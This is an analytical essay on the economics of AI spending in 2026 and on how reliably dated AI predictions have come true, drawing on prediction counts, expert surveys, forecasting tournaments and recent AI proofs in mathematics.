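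This fits McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which only about 6% of respondents credited AI with a large effect on operating profit. Gartner has predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak controls. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026), a consultant's opinion piece, quotes this prediction and gives the example of Klarna, a payments company that relied on AI to cut the cost of customer service. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far, and it planned to hire people again.

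Controlled studies find larger effects, at least on particular tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing assignments to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators gave their work higher marks. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant, and found that it helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour. But in a small METR trial in 2025, AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on software they knew well, although they thought the tools had made them faster.

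Time saved on a task benefits an employer only if workers use it for something valuable. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers with official records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but had no noticeable effect on pay or recorded hours by 2024. These studies are also dated, because they tested chatbots and simple coding assistants, while much of the AI companies' recent growth comes from agents that can do hours of work.

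National statistics are inconclusive. In February 2026 Slok wrote that data on employment, productivity and inflation showed no sign of AI, according to Fortune (2026). He recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark in the 1980s that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

### The case for the spending

Solow's remark also supports the optimists' case, because American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, less than ten years after he made it. Economists call the pattern a J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology first pays for equipment, training and failed experiments, which makes it look less productive. The gains come after it has reorganized its work. Factories that installed electricity often began by replacing their steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more in the 1920s, after they put a small motor on each machine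 and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. By 2026 companies had been using capable AI agents for only a year or so, and most had probably not finished reorganizing.

Demand also exceeds what the hyperscalers can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Sellers have an interest in saying their product is scarce, but customers' spending also suggests a shortage, since buyers don't usually pay extra for immediate delivery of something in oversupply. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, and it said in its filing that this cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts.

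Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and most of the increase seems to have come from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning those customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Few companies increase their spending ninefold without believing that they are getting something for it, though they often waste money on trials.

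The cost of running a given AI system also tends to fall quickly. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI, more than ten times as efficient within a year. The same data center could then serve far more people.

Even Bain's $6 trillion is not absurd if AI can do a large part of people's work. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, so AI companies would need revenue equal to about a tenth of that. The market could be that large if the companies' own forecasts of automated researchers and expert-level systems come true, even a few years late.

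This is a strong case that AI will eventually be worth a great deal, but a weaker one for spending $730 billion on it in 2026. A factory owner who bought electric motors too early still had working motors ten years later, but a chip bought in 2026 may be obsolete by 2032. Slok similarly thinks that the returns may come eventually, but that investors have priced shares as if they will come soon.

The shortage of computing is weak evidence that customers will pay enough to cover the companies' costs. Customers want more than the companies can supply at current prices, but those prices leave OpenAI with a loss larger than its revenue, and selling below cost can itself create excess demand. Anthropic's adjusted profit is better evidence, because it shows that a company can charge enough to cover most of its costs and still grow. It is unclear whether Anthropic can continue to do so when the new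 data centers open and its competitors have more capacity to sell.

### The sell-off and the record listing

Investors were still enthusiastic about technology shares in early October 2026. 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026) reports that Bank of America's monthly survey for October covered 161 fund managers with $453 billion under management. The share who held more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share who held less by 37 percentage points, the widest gap since August 2020. Of the managers surveyed, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not.

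The hyperscalers reported their results at the end of October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, their worst day ever, erasing $500 billion of market value, although the company's cloud revenue had doubled. Investors disliked both its spending and its slower growth in search. Amazon fell about 7%, while Microsoft rose about 4%. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, The Next Web reported. The index was slightly lower still on December 4.

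By the November survey, the net share of managers with extra technology holdings had dropped from 37% to 12%, the largest cut since June 2006. A record net 38% thought companies were investing too much in AI. Some reports, including البيان's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026), gave this as 38% of all managers, but the share who saw overinvestment must have been higher if any saw underinvestment. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) gives more of the results:

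- 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months.
- 16% wanted companies to increase capital expenditure, the lowest share since May 2020.
- 38% named hyperscalers' bonds as the likeliest source of a credit crisis, ahead of private lending at 30%.
- 3% expected a recession.

Fund managers can change their minds quickly, and a survey taken just after a fall in prices partly reflects that fall. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites Reuters, which linked the cut to worries that data center construction could slow after the American midterm elections. The answers about bonds are more interesting because they show that managers had begun to worry about how companies were paying for the data centers.

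Two days after the survey came out, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the company's value at the listing at $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, which implied a value of about $2 trillion.

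At a $2 trillion valuation, investors were paying about 30 times Anthropic's yearly revenue. If the company stopped growing, it would have to make $200 billion of profit a year to give them a 10% return. At its current adjusted margin of 15%, that would take $1.3 trillion of revenue, about 20 times what it has now. At a 30% margin, it would take about $670 billion.

An investor can believe that the hyperscalers are spending too much and still consistently buy Anthropic's shares. If the hyperscalers build too many data centers, rents will fall, and companies that rent computers will benefit. But Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, so it could be locked into older, higher prices while newer competitors rent for less. OpenAI, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times'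 *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

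## How often dated AI predictions have come true

Anyone who pays 30 times a company's yearly revenue for its shares is relying on predictions, so it would help to know how often AI predictions come true. The cases described so far can't show this, because most are famous for something that went wrong, and few people remember a promise that a company kept. Several researchers have counted predictions more systematically and reached very different results.

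### The count of 239 promises

The most recent count is by Beating, a Chinese outlet, in the study of 914 AI companies that 虎嗅 published in December 2026. Beating collected 239 public predictions and promises with a definite target year, made by researchers, businesspeople and governments since 1958. It gives a verdict on 124 of them:

| Outcome | Number | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 13 | 10% |
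| Met late | 5 | 4% |
| Partly met | 17 | 14% |
| Not met | 89 | 72% |

The other 115 promises have no verdict. Most of them presumably aren't due yet, though some may be too vague to score. Beating was right to leave them out of its 10% success rate, which would otherwise be 5%. If promises that came true late or only in part are counted too, the rate rises to 28% of those scored.

Musk's 78 promises include five of the 13 kept on time, so everybody else kept eight. The rate without Musk depends on how many of his promises Beating scored. If it scored all 78, the others kept eight out of 46, or 17%. If it scored only the five he kept, they kept eight out of 119, or 7%. Either way, the rate is low even without Musk. But 95 of the promises concern driverless cars, so the sample is a poor guide to the rest of AI.

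Beating also concludes that when the industry promises something in three years, it may take ten or more. The five late promises took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised, and for the median unmet promise, 3.7 times the promised period has already passed. (The chess prediction falls outside that range, since by Beating's own account it took 39 years instead of ten.) These ratios can mislead because they depend on how long the promised period was. A promise made in 2016 for 2017 and still unmet in 2026 has a ratio of 10, while an unmet promise made in 1960 for 1980 has a ratio of only 3.3, although it is 46 years overdue. Because 72% of the scored promises haven't come true, nobody can yet say how long the typical one takes.

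Outside forecasters can do much better than 10%. The State of AI Report got 48% of its forecasts right, though these cover only the year ahead and can be limited to events that are already likely.

### Predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), looked only at when people expected machines to match human intelligence. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

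Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and rounded it down, so 2030 to 2051 became 2040. He used the median answer for a group of experts. He left the date unchanged if the prediction was about something slightly more or less than human-level AI.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). If people had spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, only about 13% would have fallen in any ten-year window. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

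The British mathematician I. J. Good's predictions show how a forecast date can move later. As Muehlhauser documents, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years ahead, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years ahead.

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had expired, and all 15 were wrong. Human-level AI hadn't arrived, so every prediction dated before 2012 had to be wrong, and no prediction could yet be confirmed as correct. The predictions will also largely succeed or fail together because they are all about the same event. The study shows how people chose their dates, but it can't give a success rate for AI predictions in general.

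The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight methods. An expert who used a model instead of intuition was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

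Armstrong then supplied new figures with the predictors sorted by occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everybody | 36% | 22% |

If the dates were spread evenly over 75 years, 20% would fall in the first column. Ordinary AI researchers chose that period only slightly more often than that, while futurists and people trying to build human-level AI chose it much more often. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the groups do seem to differ, and the claim that expertise makes no difference is no longer supported.

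### Whether AI has always been overhyped

Muehlhauser found only one clear period, from 1956 to 1973, when AI researchers were overconfident about achieving human-level AI. He was checking the common argument that today's forecasts deserve a discount because researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade. After 1973, few experts described human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The published forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of it between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, not human-level AI.

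Muehlhauser also found that three groups supplied 71% of the 65 forecasts in the collection, which was an edited version of the one Armstrong and Sotala used. The earliest AI scientists made five of the forecasts, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s made 18, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. Collectors with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

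The 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists is a better sample of opinion at the time than widely quoted predictions, because it didn't select people for being quotable. The largest group of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. This rarely quoted prediction was correct, as no such machine existed by the end of 2022.

It's easy to find a pattern in a few famous episodes. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) described a cycle, repeating every 30 years from 1958, in which early successes were followed by philosophical criticism and then by difficulties or stagnation. That pattern rests on three episodes, in 1958, 1988 and 2018, and therefore on two intervals. The criticism appeared on schedule in 2018, but GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 followed two years later.

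### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on January 1, 2018, and has graded the same list every year since, so he can't drop the ones that turned out wrong.

In the newest edition, from the summer of 2026, he scored seven more predictions, some of them up to 18 months early. That leaves 19 open, none due before 2030. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He counts this as correct because Waymo expected to be in about ten cities by the end of 2026 and couldn't plausibly expand fivefold in a year. Another was that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He scored that early too, because he knew of no robot that could do even one of them reliably.

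In January, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. How well they held up depends on their form, because he mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which comes true if it happens late or never. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars has a deadline. It is that a major city will ban human drivers from a substantial area by 2031, and Brooks now considers it in grave danger of failing.

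This record is good evidence that the dates companies gave in 2018 were too early, but weaker evidence that Brooks can tell when things will happen. He predicted that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work somebody had already published. Language models fit that well enough, but he admits he had no idea they would be what came next and was lucky with the date.

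The score on a list of predictions depends on what its author leaves out, even if the list is fixed in advance. Brooks almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200. He dropped it because he knew too little about the subject, which was sensible but also improved his score.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Counts of missed deadlines leave out predictions that were too cautious, but surveys and forecasting contests can catch them.

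In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do every job. The first results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the latest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
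|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The shift shows that progress had surprised the experts, though their forecasts can't be scored yet because machines haven't reached either milestone. The gap between the columns is a reason for caution. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, which means the wording of the question changed the answer far more than a year of rapid progress did.

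The researchers who ran the 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones, which they expected would test the experts' accuracy within a decade. The experts expected AI to write good high school essays by 2026, and it could do so about three years early. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot did.

Forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%.

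Steinhardt then made forecasts for 2023 himself and did better. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, the result fell at the 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his forecasts. Other forecasters again predicted too little progress.

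#### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides the broadest evidence. It scores predictions that 169 people made between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The two groups did about equally well across the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

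Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), are those each group assigned to the results that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
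| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages are 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters, as the Longterm Wiki also reports. The experts had expected the Olympiad result around 2030 and the superforecasters around 2035.

All four results occurred, which is stronger evidence than one such surprise would be. If the results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of all four. They weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models helped with every test. But even if all four had depended entirely on one advance, the chance of them all occurring could not have been higher than the experts' lowest figure, 8.6%, or the superforecasters' lowest, 2.3%. The institute wrote the questions in 2022, so nobody picked them later for their surprising answers.

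The institute found a similar error in biology. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, most of the experts predicted that AI wouldn't reach a certain dangerous level of ability until 2030. AI had already reached that level in early 2025.

### Mathematics ahead of the forecasts

Mathematicians who helped Epoch AI write the FrontierMath benchmark called its research-level problems "our best guesses for challenges that would stump AI". The best score was 2% when the benchmark appeared in November 2024. Within months, OpenAI's o3 reached 25%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

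By then AI had moved on to problems that no person had solved. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) lists the main results. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Hundreds of smaller solutions followed in October.

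On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). It has passed several independent checks. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

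In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from insight, which may come tomorrow or never. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved, and that the hypothesis was so old that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. Without forecasts to compare it with, it is hard to say how early the proof was.

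The closest thing to a forecast of the 2026 proofs is in the 2016 survey. Its median expert thought AI would need about 43 years, until around 2059, to come up with and prove theorems worthy of the top journals. AI has done a large part of this more than 30 years early, but it hasn't fully met the milestone because people had posed the famous problems it solved in 2026. Newell and Simon had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967, so by their forecast the same proofs came decades late.

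De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that AI-generated proofs don't. Their objection matters for mathematics, and it would matter in judging a forecast that AI will help people understand prime numbers. But if the forecast is only that AI will establish whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a correct proof would fulfil it even without giving people insight.

### What a fair sample would need

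A list of famous misses can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other predictions its compilers left out. Suppose half of 200 predictions come true, and writers later quote one in five of the misses, which make good stories, but only one in 50 of the hits. The resulting list would contain 20 misses and two hits, a success rate of 9% instead of the true 50%. This selection could partly explain Beating's 10%, since people repeat a broken promise about a million robotaxis more often than a kept promise about a software feature.

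Lists of surprises are also selective. Writers who want to show that experts underestimate AI are more likely to mention the MATH benchmark and the Riemann hypothesis than folding laundry.

A fair sample would include every dated prediction from sources chosen in advance, such as the press releases and earnings calls of 50 companies during one year. Brooks did something similar on a small scale. In March 2017 he saved a web page that collected predictions about driverless cars, and by January 2020 none of them had come true. He saved the list before the deadlines, so he hadn't selected it for failure. But it covered only one technology, and the later deadlines hadn't passed by January 2020.

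Another approach is to write the questions first and then ask people for probabilities. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a contest that Metaculus and the AI Index ran in 2019, which had 100 questions drawn from structured interviews and received about 2,700 predictions. They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

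The participants' average score was 0.146, about what a forecaster would get who was always 82% sure and right 82% of the time. People can evidently predict some things about AI a year or so ahead. But many of the questions hadn't resolved when the score was calculated, and the ones that resolve first may be the easiest to predict.

Whichever method researchers use, they would need impartial graders and predictions whose deadlines have passed. They should also include forecasts that something will not happen before a certain date, because those can reveal progress that came sooner than predicted.

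To reliably tell a 10% success rate for company promises from a 20% rate for outsiders' forecasts, researchers would need about 200 expired predictions of each kind, all reasonably independent of one another. Beating scored only 124 predictions in total.

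## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases can help explain why dated promises fail, but they can't show how often. A good explanation should fit most of the misses, and it should fit them better than it fits the promises people kept.

| Promise | Deadline | Who paid | Main obstacle | Delivered | Funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic translation in important fields | January 1959 | US military, CIA and NSF | Choosing word meanings takes knowledge that isn't in the text | Rough output by the mid-1960s, fluent output around 2016 | Mostly ended after the 1966 review |
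| A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | US military agencies; in Britain, the research council | Combinatorial explosion | 1997 | Britain cut AI research after the 1973 review |
| Machines that converse and translate (Japan); vehicles that scout (US) | Early 1990s | Governments and large companies | Brittle rules that were costly to maintain | Parallel computers and a logistics program, around 1991 | DARPA cut AI after 1987; Japan paid to the end |
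| Better cancer advice (IBM); AI that reads scans better than radiologists (Hinton) | None; 2021 or 2026 | IBM, hospitals and investors | No agreed right answers; unfamiliar scans | Programs that read some conditions well, by 2026 | IBM sold the business in 2022 |
| Driverless cars and taxis | 2019–2021 | Carmakers, Alphabet and venture investors | Rare situations | Waymo taxis in 15 US cities by October 2026 | Fell 85% in two years, then passed its old peak |
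| AI software sales of $150–200 billion | 2025 | Business customers and investors | Sellers can't easily charge extra for AI | About $64–180 billion, depending on the definition | Investment fell 44% from 2021 to 2023, but customers spent more |
| AI that writes 90% of code; an AI research intern | September 2025; September 2026 | Investors and cloud companies | Long or loosely defined tasks | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026; an intern by OpenAI's own definition | Still rising |
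| $385 billion a year from equipment bought in 2026 | About 2031 | Hyperscalers and their lenders | Customers' gains are still small | OpenAI and Anthropic take in $108 billion a year | Still rising, though share prices have fallen |

Nobody promised the revenue in the last row, but the buyers need it before the chips wear out, so they have a deadline anyway.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames the repeated overconfidence about AI on mistaken ideas about intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four of them.

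One mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Dostert made this mistake when he expected the six rules of 1954 to remain basic to all scientific translation. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems" and then tried to apply the quiz-playing system to cancer. But the fallacy doesn't explain the delays with driverless cars. A car that drives itself around a sunny suburb is partway to one that can handle San Francisco, but the companies underestimated how far they still had to go.

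People also misjudge which tasks are hard. They can walk down a crowded sidewalk without thinking, so they assume it is simple, but such tasks have been harder for machines than chess or algebra. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Simon once said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognize their mother. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably do it then or soon. A person can notice in less than a second that a pedestrian is about to step off the curb, but carmakers have spent billions of dollars trying to get cars to do it. The paradox doesn't explain why the chess prediction came true about 30 years late, because chess takes slow, deliberate thought.

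In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for names that suggest more than a program does. If a researcher calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND", people tend to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead to see whether anyone was still convinced. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds", but Watson for Oncology took its recommendations from a couple of dozen doctors. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's motor vehicle department that the feature wasn't capable of autonomous driving. Names had little to do with the failures at Ford and GM, whose promises were clear enough.

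The last fallacy Mitchell lists is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body or emotions. The cases give little support for calling this a fallacy. Computers learned to translate without bodies, and driverless cars, which have bodies of a sort, were years late.

### Mitchell's argument after 2025 and 2026

Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Her examples of the first-step fallacy were Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, which people had called a "step toward general intelligence". She was right about Deep Blue and Watson, since neither led to anything much more general. But GPT-3's descendants can write software, translate, give advice and prove theorems. She also listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and it is now one of the things they do best.

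Moravec's paradox has held up better. Mitchell wrote that complex mathematics was relatively easy for machines, and AI systems have since achieved gold-medal-level scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while robots still struggle with laundry. A forecaster who accepted this part of her argument in 2021 would have correctly expected faster progress in mathematics than in housework.

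Mitchell has become less certain about whether intelligence needs a body. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she called herself agnostic on the question, though she thought having a body made learning more efficient. She was surprised by how fast AI had taken off, but doubted that language models yet had the "world models" people use to deal with new situations.

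She still argues that researchers lack good ways to measure what machines can do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) recounts her warning about a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by people who knew the answer. AI models can similarly pass a test by picking up patterns in their training data that happen to match the right answers. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on a reading test, but it doesn't apply well to the new proofs. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there was no answer for Claude to pick up, and a computer has checked every step.

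It is less clear how much AI's success in mathematics implies about other fields. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes the mathematician Jeremy Avigad, who thinks companies are interested in mathematics because combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision may be the key to general intelligence. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, is more skeptical that progress in mathematics will extend to other fields. OpenAI's models went from grade-school arithmetic to the Navier–Stokes problem in three years, but Mukunda argues that learning more gets harder the more one already knows. At the other extreme, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence that it does "clear".

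Experiments on AI research give Mukunda some support. In the same year that AI solved famous mathematical problems, experts rejected both papers that agents produced in Kirgis and colleagues' study. But the same general-purpose models were much better at research in 2026 than in 2025, so the two abilities are evidently related. Mitchell's fallacy is a useful reminder that one impressive result proves little about other tasks, but investors can't use it to predict which results will lead to further progress. In 2021 it would have been as much a reason to doubt GPT-3 as to doubt Watson.

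### From demonstration to deployment

Many of the missed deadlines began with a demonstration on inputs the makers had chosen. Georgetown's linguists picked their own Russian sentences, and a driverless car with many unsolved problems could usually complete a ten-mile drive. According to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022), early researchers commonly thought they could get from toy problems to real ones with faster computers and more memory, but the combinatorial explosion often made this impossible.

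This explanation also accounts for some of the successes. A chess program has to win only one match and a proof has to be right only once, so a single successful demonstration reaches the milestone. A machine translator, an AI cancer adviser or a driverless taxi has to handle whatever text, patients or traffic it encounters. XCON also had to handle whatever orders came in, but it could succeed because DEC's catalog limited what those orders could contain.

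The consequences of a failure also matter. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a task that would take four hours by hand. The agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes ten minutes. If the programmer redoes the failures, the average task takes two hours and ten minutes, so the agent saves almost half the time. A taxi that completes only half its journeys, by contrast, is useless. This difference is probably one reason AI agents spread so quickly among programmers even though they still often failed.

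Researchers are now trying to directly measure the gap between clean tasks and messy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending machine businesses, and a real cafe and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats this gap as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

The gap doesn't explain everything. In 2020, Forrester doubted whether sellers could charge extra for AI software. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because of payment rules and insurance, which would matter even if the scan-reading programs were perfect.

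### Schedules that raise money

Sociologists have studied promises of this kind since the 1990s. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose studying how people use claims about the future to get money and coordinate their work today. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe this as a cycle. Researchers promise a technology, and once others accept the promise, the field has to deliver it. That brings in funding and lets the researchers work for a time without having to show a profit. The work then leads to new promises.

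XCON's delivery date is a small example, since it began as John McDermott's guess. On a larger scale, after Japan promised a fifth generation of computers, American and British officials felt they needed a program too.

A promise can also make a technology more likely to succeed by attracting investment, talent and legitimacy, according to Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), as summarized in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026). Beating similarly argues that an optimistic schedule brings in money before the technology exists, and that much research would get no money without one. If so, some work that eventually succeeded would not have been funded without the deadlines it missed.

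Funders deserve some of the blame. Toosi and colleagues report that after the disappointments of the 1960s, DARPA began asking applicants for specific timelines and deliverables. This makes promises easier to check, but it can also reward optimism. Suppose ten teams honestly estimate the length of a project that will take ten years, and their estimates range from five to 15 years. If the funder picks the team with the shortest estimate, the project will finish five years late.

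The need for money helps explain the promises made by Tesla, IBM and the AI companies. It doesn't explain the chess prediction well, since Simon made it in a banquet speech to people who scheduled factory work. And Georgetown got its first grant more than two years after Dostert's forecast.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the vaguest promises last longest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Because people disagree about what it is and when it will come, investors can keep believing in it after disappointments that would end their belief in a more specific product. This argument fits OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity better than it fits Altman's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wouldn't have named a month if it had only wanted to avoid being proved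 wrong.

### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long their own work will take even when they aren't raising money. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students expected to need 34 days and took 56, and about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

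Kahneman had made the same mistake while helping to write a school textbook in the 1970s. Each team member guessed that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams all along but had still guessed about two.

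Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the record of similar projects and adjusting only for clear differences. For a company's promise about a product, one could start at about 10%, the share that Beating found came true on time. A precise target for a narrow task, such as XCON's, would justify a much higher figure.

Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. This tendency, the planning fallacy, fits GM, Ford and Baidu, which were predicting their own work, and Strategic Computing, whose planners needed several advances to arrive together. It doesn't explain Hinton's forecast, which was mostly about other people's products.

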